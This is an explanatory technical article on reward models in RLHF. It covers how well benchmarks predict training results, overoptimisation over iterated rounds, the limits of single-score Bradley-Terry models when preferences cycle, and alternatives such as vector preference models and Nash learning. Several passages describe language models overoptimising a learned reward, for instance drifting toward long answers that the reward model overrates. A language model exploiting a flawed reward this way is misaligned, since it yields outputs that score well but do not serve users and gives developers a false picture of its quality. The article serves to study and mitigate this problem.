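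Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of this drop may come from the format, which requires a model to score the correct answer above three wrong ones. A model that is right on 90% of pairs would do this only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time if its errors were independent.

Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, including mathematics and coding. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their average results on these tests was 0.87. This is good evidence that the benchmark can help in choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling with a moderate number of responses, although 16 is far below the numbers at which overoptimisation may begin.

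The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 mostly raised it to about 60, so within that range a higher benchmark score did not indicate a better reward model for training.

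Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They had been built from a different version of the language model or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a good reward model's recipe to train one from their own language model, instead of downloading the one with the highest score.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before judging and had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each was used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one language model kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests while the other collapsed.

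Accuracy can mislead because it counts all wrong rankings equally. Misranking two bad answers that the language model almost never writes does little harm, but overrating an answer it can easily learn to write may ruin the training run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors help training, and proposes accuracy measures that weight errors by their harm. These usually predicted the trained language model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with the results of both best-of-N and PPO than other benchmarks' scores do.

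### Fresh comparisons of current outputs

The most direct remedy is to have annotators compare the outputs the language model now writes. In the length example, the developer would notice that training had made the answers very long and ask annotators to compare answers of 900 and 1,000 words. The shorter answer is worth 2.75 points more and would win 94% of the time.

With both $L$ and $L^2$ as features, 100 such comparisons reduce the standard error of the score gap between 1,000-word and 100-word answers from 5.5 to 1.7. Another 100 comparisons of short answers would reduce it only to 5.3. A reward model with length as its only feature would benefit less, because a straight line cannot rise for short answers and fall for long ones.

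Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeating the whole process. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the gains add up to

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k .$$

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, and the fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$.

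In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the annotator. The researchers then trained a new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and optimised a 410-million-parameter language model against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

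Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds and the true score rose, but for most methods the gains became small after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Old comparisons still help because they cover outputs that the language model might produce again.

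The starting point of each round mattered too. Restarting from the original language model was reliable but limited how far training could go. Continuing from the latest version risked carrying over flaws from earlier rounds, and language models that had overoptimised early often did not recover. Wolf and colleagues used very small models, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current ones.

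New comparisons also can't correct a mistake that annotators share, such as a preference for long answers that don't help the user. The simulations by Gao, Aouad and Wolf and their colleagues leave out this problem, because the reward model that supplied the labels in each one also scored the results.

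## When is a single score the wrong model of preference?

New comparisons also can't correct an error that comes from the form of the model. A reward model predicts every comparison from the difference between two scores. Fang and colleagues show how restrictive this is by counting. $N$ outputs form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair could have its own win probability. Scores supply only $N-1$ free numbers, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. For 1,000 outputs, the model has only 999 free numbers to represent 499,500 probabilities.

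### Probabilities that no scores can produce

Scores force the probabilities to fit together. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1 point, so A must beat C 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model therefore satisfies a condition called strong stochastic transitivity:

$$p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12\ \text{ and }\ p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}).$$

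Replacing the logistic function with another rising curve, as the Thurstone model does, doesn't remove this condition. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) also defines weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that $p_{AC}\ge\tfrac12$.

Now suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. This cycle violates both conditions. Scores that reproduced it would need

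$$r_A-r_B=r_B-r_C=r_C-r_A=\ln 2\approx0.69.$$

The three score differences always add up to zero, but here they would have to add up to 2.08. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however many comparisons they make.

A single person can have cyclic preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose a reader picks the more accurate of two answers when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and otherwise picks the shorter one. One answer is long and accurate, another is short and inaccurate, and a third falls between them on both. If the difference in accuracy is obvious only between the long and short answers, the reader prefers the middle answer to the long one, the short answer to the middle one, and the long answer to the short one.

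### Consistent people whose majorities form a cycle

A cycle can also arise when every person is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox, a classic result about voting:

| Share of people | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
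| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Two thirds of these people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Pooling their comparisons produces the cycle above.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. They also prove that in any longer cycle, some three of the responses form a cycle themselves. In a simulation with three responses, about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible rankings gave a cycle. With at least three annotators and random rankings, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows.

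If three annotators rank responses at random, their majority preferences among any three given responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. A list of 100 responses contains 33 non-overlapping sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least $1-(17/18)^{33}\approx85\%$.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but their theorem is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It concerns majority votes among a fixed number of annotators. Each annotator's ranking is either completely random or follows the Plackett-Luce formula, with strengths in a limited range. Across the whole population, that formula gives exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a single score would represent the population perfectly. The majority votes form cycles because a few annotators are a small sample of the population.

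Pooling can also mislead without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, A, B. The majorities agree with the order A, B, C. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit is as follows:

| Result | Actual share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 100% | 82% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 60% | 42% |

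The fitted model ranks C above B, although 60% of people prefer B to C. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks outputs by total wins, and C wins more often overall than B because it sometimes beats A. Some reward function agrees with every majority, but training doesn't find it. Giving each rater separate weights would avoid pooling their preferences, but few raters make enough comparisons to estimate those weights.

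### The nearest Bradley-Terry model

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out what training finds when no scores fit. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true win probability and $\hat p_{ij}$ the model's prediction. Apart from a constant, the Bradley-Terry loss is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\{i,j\}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{ij}\,\|\,\hat p_{ij})\big],$$

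where the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the truth on the pairs that annotators compared.

How often each pair is compared can then decide the ranking. In the cycle of A, B and C, suppose 45% of comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C, and only 10% between C and A. The fit puts A first and C last, with a gap of 0.37 points between adjacent outputs, and predicts that A beats C 68% of the time, when in fact C beats A 67% of the time. If A and B were the rarely compared pair instead, B would come first and A last.

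Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on synthetic data with 16 possible responses. They trained one network on comparisons that followed the Bradley-Terry model, and another on comparisons that violated it but had the same nearest Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, both networks came close to the same scores. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first network and 6.6 for the second.

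Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the single score is exactly right. For each prompt, the data must be as if one process produced the winning responses and another independently produced the losing ones. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. Creating each winner by editing the loser breaks this independence, so they treat such data as a warning sign.

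### Near-copies in a list

A single score per answer can also fail when people choose from more than two answers. Suppose people like answers A and B equally, so each is the first choice half the time. A developer then adds a copy of A that differs by one word. Most people would still choose B half the time and split the other half between A and its copy. But the Plackett-Luce model gives answers with equal scores equal shares, so B's predicted share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after an example in which repainting half of a city's buses should not change how many people travel by car.

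The same assumption distorts scores learned from such choices. Suppose a language model writes eight near-copies of A and one B, and annotators pick the best of the nine. If B wins half the time and each copy of A wins one time in 16, the fitted score of B is $\ln 8\approx2.1$ points higher than A's. The reward model would favour unusual answers because their wins were split among fewer copies. Direct comparisons of A with B avoid this, since each would win half the time.

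### Two numbers for each output

A model can represent cycles and still share parameters across outputs if it gives each output a short vector instead of one score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, call their version the general preference model. It describes output $i$ by $k$ pairs of numbers $(a_{il},b_{il})$, which a trained head computes from the embedding. The predicted probability is

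$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma(s_{ij}),\qquad s_{ij}=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\big(a_{il}\,b_{jl}-b_{il}\,a_{jl}\big).$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign of $s_{ij}$, so the two outputs' chances of being preferred add up to 1. With $k=1$, $a_i=r_i$ and $b_i=1$, the formula becomes $r_i-r_j$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The same two numbers can represent the cycle. The vectors $(0.89,\,0)$ for A, $(-0.45,\,0.77)$ for B and $(-0.45,\,-0.77)$ for C have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. With these vectors, $s_{AB}$, $s_{BC}$ and $s_{CA}$ are all about 0.69, so each output beats the next with probability about 2/3.

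Two numbers are generally too few to represent outputs that differ in overall quality and also form a cycle. Four are enough, with two for the score and two for the cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explicitly separates the score from the cycle. Niranjan and Rajkumar's earlier feature-based model combines them, and only the antisymmetric part of its $d\times d$ matrix affects the predictions.

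The first results column below shows the number of free parameters when every output has its own vector. The second shows the number of weights in a linear head on a 4,096-dimensional embedding.

| Numbers per output | Free numbers for 1,000 outputs | Weights in a shared head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single score) | 999 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 1,997 | 8,192 |
| 8 | 7,964 | 32,768 |
| No limit | 499,500 | 8.4 million |

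Short vectors also save computation. To compare 500 responses with one another, the language model processes each response once, and the products of the vectors take little extra computation. A model that reads two responses together, like Pan's small encoders, would have to process 124,750 pairs.

### What the extra numbers gained

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with cycles by changing the quality that decided each comparison. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The general preference model predicted every comparison in all four correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. No set of scores can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so three of the four Bradley-Terry results were close to the maximum of 67%, although Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry results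 to random guessing.

They also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. With Gemma 2B, the average was 74.9% for the single-score model and 82.3% for the new model, which used six numbers per output. With Llama 3.1 8B and eight numbers per output, it rose from 90.6% to 91.9%. These gains probably don't come from representing cycles, because a single score can correctly rank any set of pairs that share no outputs. The new model also differed in scaling every vector to the same length, which limits the predicted gaps, and in using a gate to weight each vector's pairs of numbers according to the prompt.

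The researchers then trained language models with each kind of preference model and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the responses. The general preference model gave the higher win rate in all 12 settings. But it also led to longer responses, and after a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry model did better in 10 of the 12. So this experiment doesn't show that the extra flexibility produces better answers.

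### The case for keeping one score

A single score is easier to fit. For a linear head, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest value. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model that can represent cycles has a convex loss. For example, reversing the sign of all the vectors for A, B and C leaves every prediction unchanged, so both versions fit equally well. Halfway between them, every vector is zero and every prediction is 50%, which fits worse. With a convex loss, the halfway point could never fit worse than both ends. Full fine-tuning removes this advantage, because a deep network's loss isn't convex even with a single score.

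When data is sparse, the choice of training dataset can also matter more than the form of the model. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF, 74.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4% on SHP and 82.2% on UltraFeedback itself. An existing reward model labelled the test pairs, so they contained no cycles. The 8-percentage-point range came from differences between the training datasets, which a more flexible model would not remove.

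A score also gives training a clear target. When preferences form a cycle, a developer could replace A with C, C with B, and B with A. Each new answer would beat the previous one two thirds of the time, yet the developer would end up back at A.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a game. It looks for a language model $\pi$ whose responses do as well as possible against the strongest opponent $\pi'$:

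$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

For the cycle of A, B and C, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, because no opponent then wins more than half of the comparisons. Liu and colleagues see this variety as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences that fully optimising a score would suppress. Varying the answer makes sense for questions of opinion, but less so for questions with one correct answer.

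They also prove that, without ties, the game has a single best answer exactly when one response beats every other by a majority, even if the remaining responses form cycles. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fourth response also has the most wins, so a Bradley-Terry model would pick it too. Best-of-N sampling is therefore safer than the impossibility theorem might suggest, provided that the best answer beats every response in the cycles.

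### How often do cycles appear?

A typical reward dataset cannot show a cycle directly, because that requires three outputs that annotators have compared with one another, and most outputs appear only once. Three comparisons, one per pair, would still be weak evidence, since a cycle can arise by chance. With 100 judgements per pair, a true preference share of 67% would lie about 3.3 standard errors above one half, so testing one set of three outputs takes about 300 judgements.

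Psychologists have reported cycles in human choices since Tversky's experiments in 1969. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) cites several of these studies, along with others that dispute how common real cycles are.

More recent measurements cover language models, which often serve as annotators. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models as judges on two public preference datasets, varying the order of the answers to reduce position effects. The 8-billion-parameter model had an overall intransitivity rate of 10.8%. Judging by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three answers. A judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model also produces some cycles by chance (13% in the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0), so noise alone could explain the measured rate.

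*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined 20 language models' own choices and found fewer preference cycles in more capable models (correlation −0.67). Some cycles arose because models favoured whichever option was in a certain position. Others may come from pooling a model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how one model can switch between several consistent orderings, so that its combined choices look cyclic, like those of a divided group of people.

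Even when each output appears only once, shared features can reveal a cycle among kinds of answer. A developer can fit a single-score head and a two-number head to the same embeddings and test how well each predicts new comparisons. The single-score head should be a small network with at least as many weights as the two-number head, which might otherwise do better just because it is larger.
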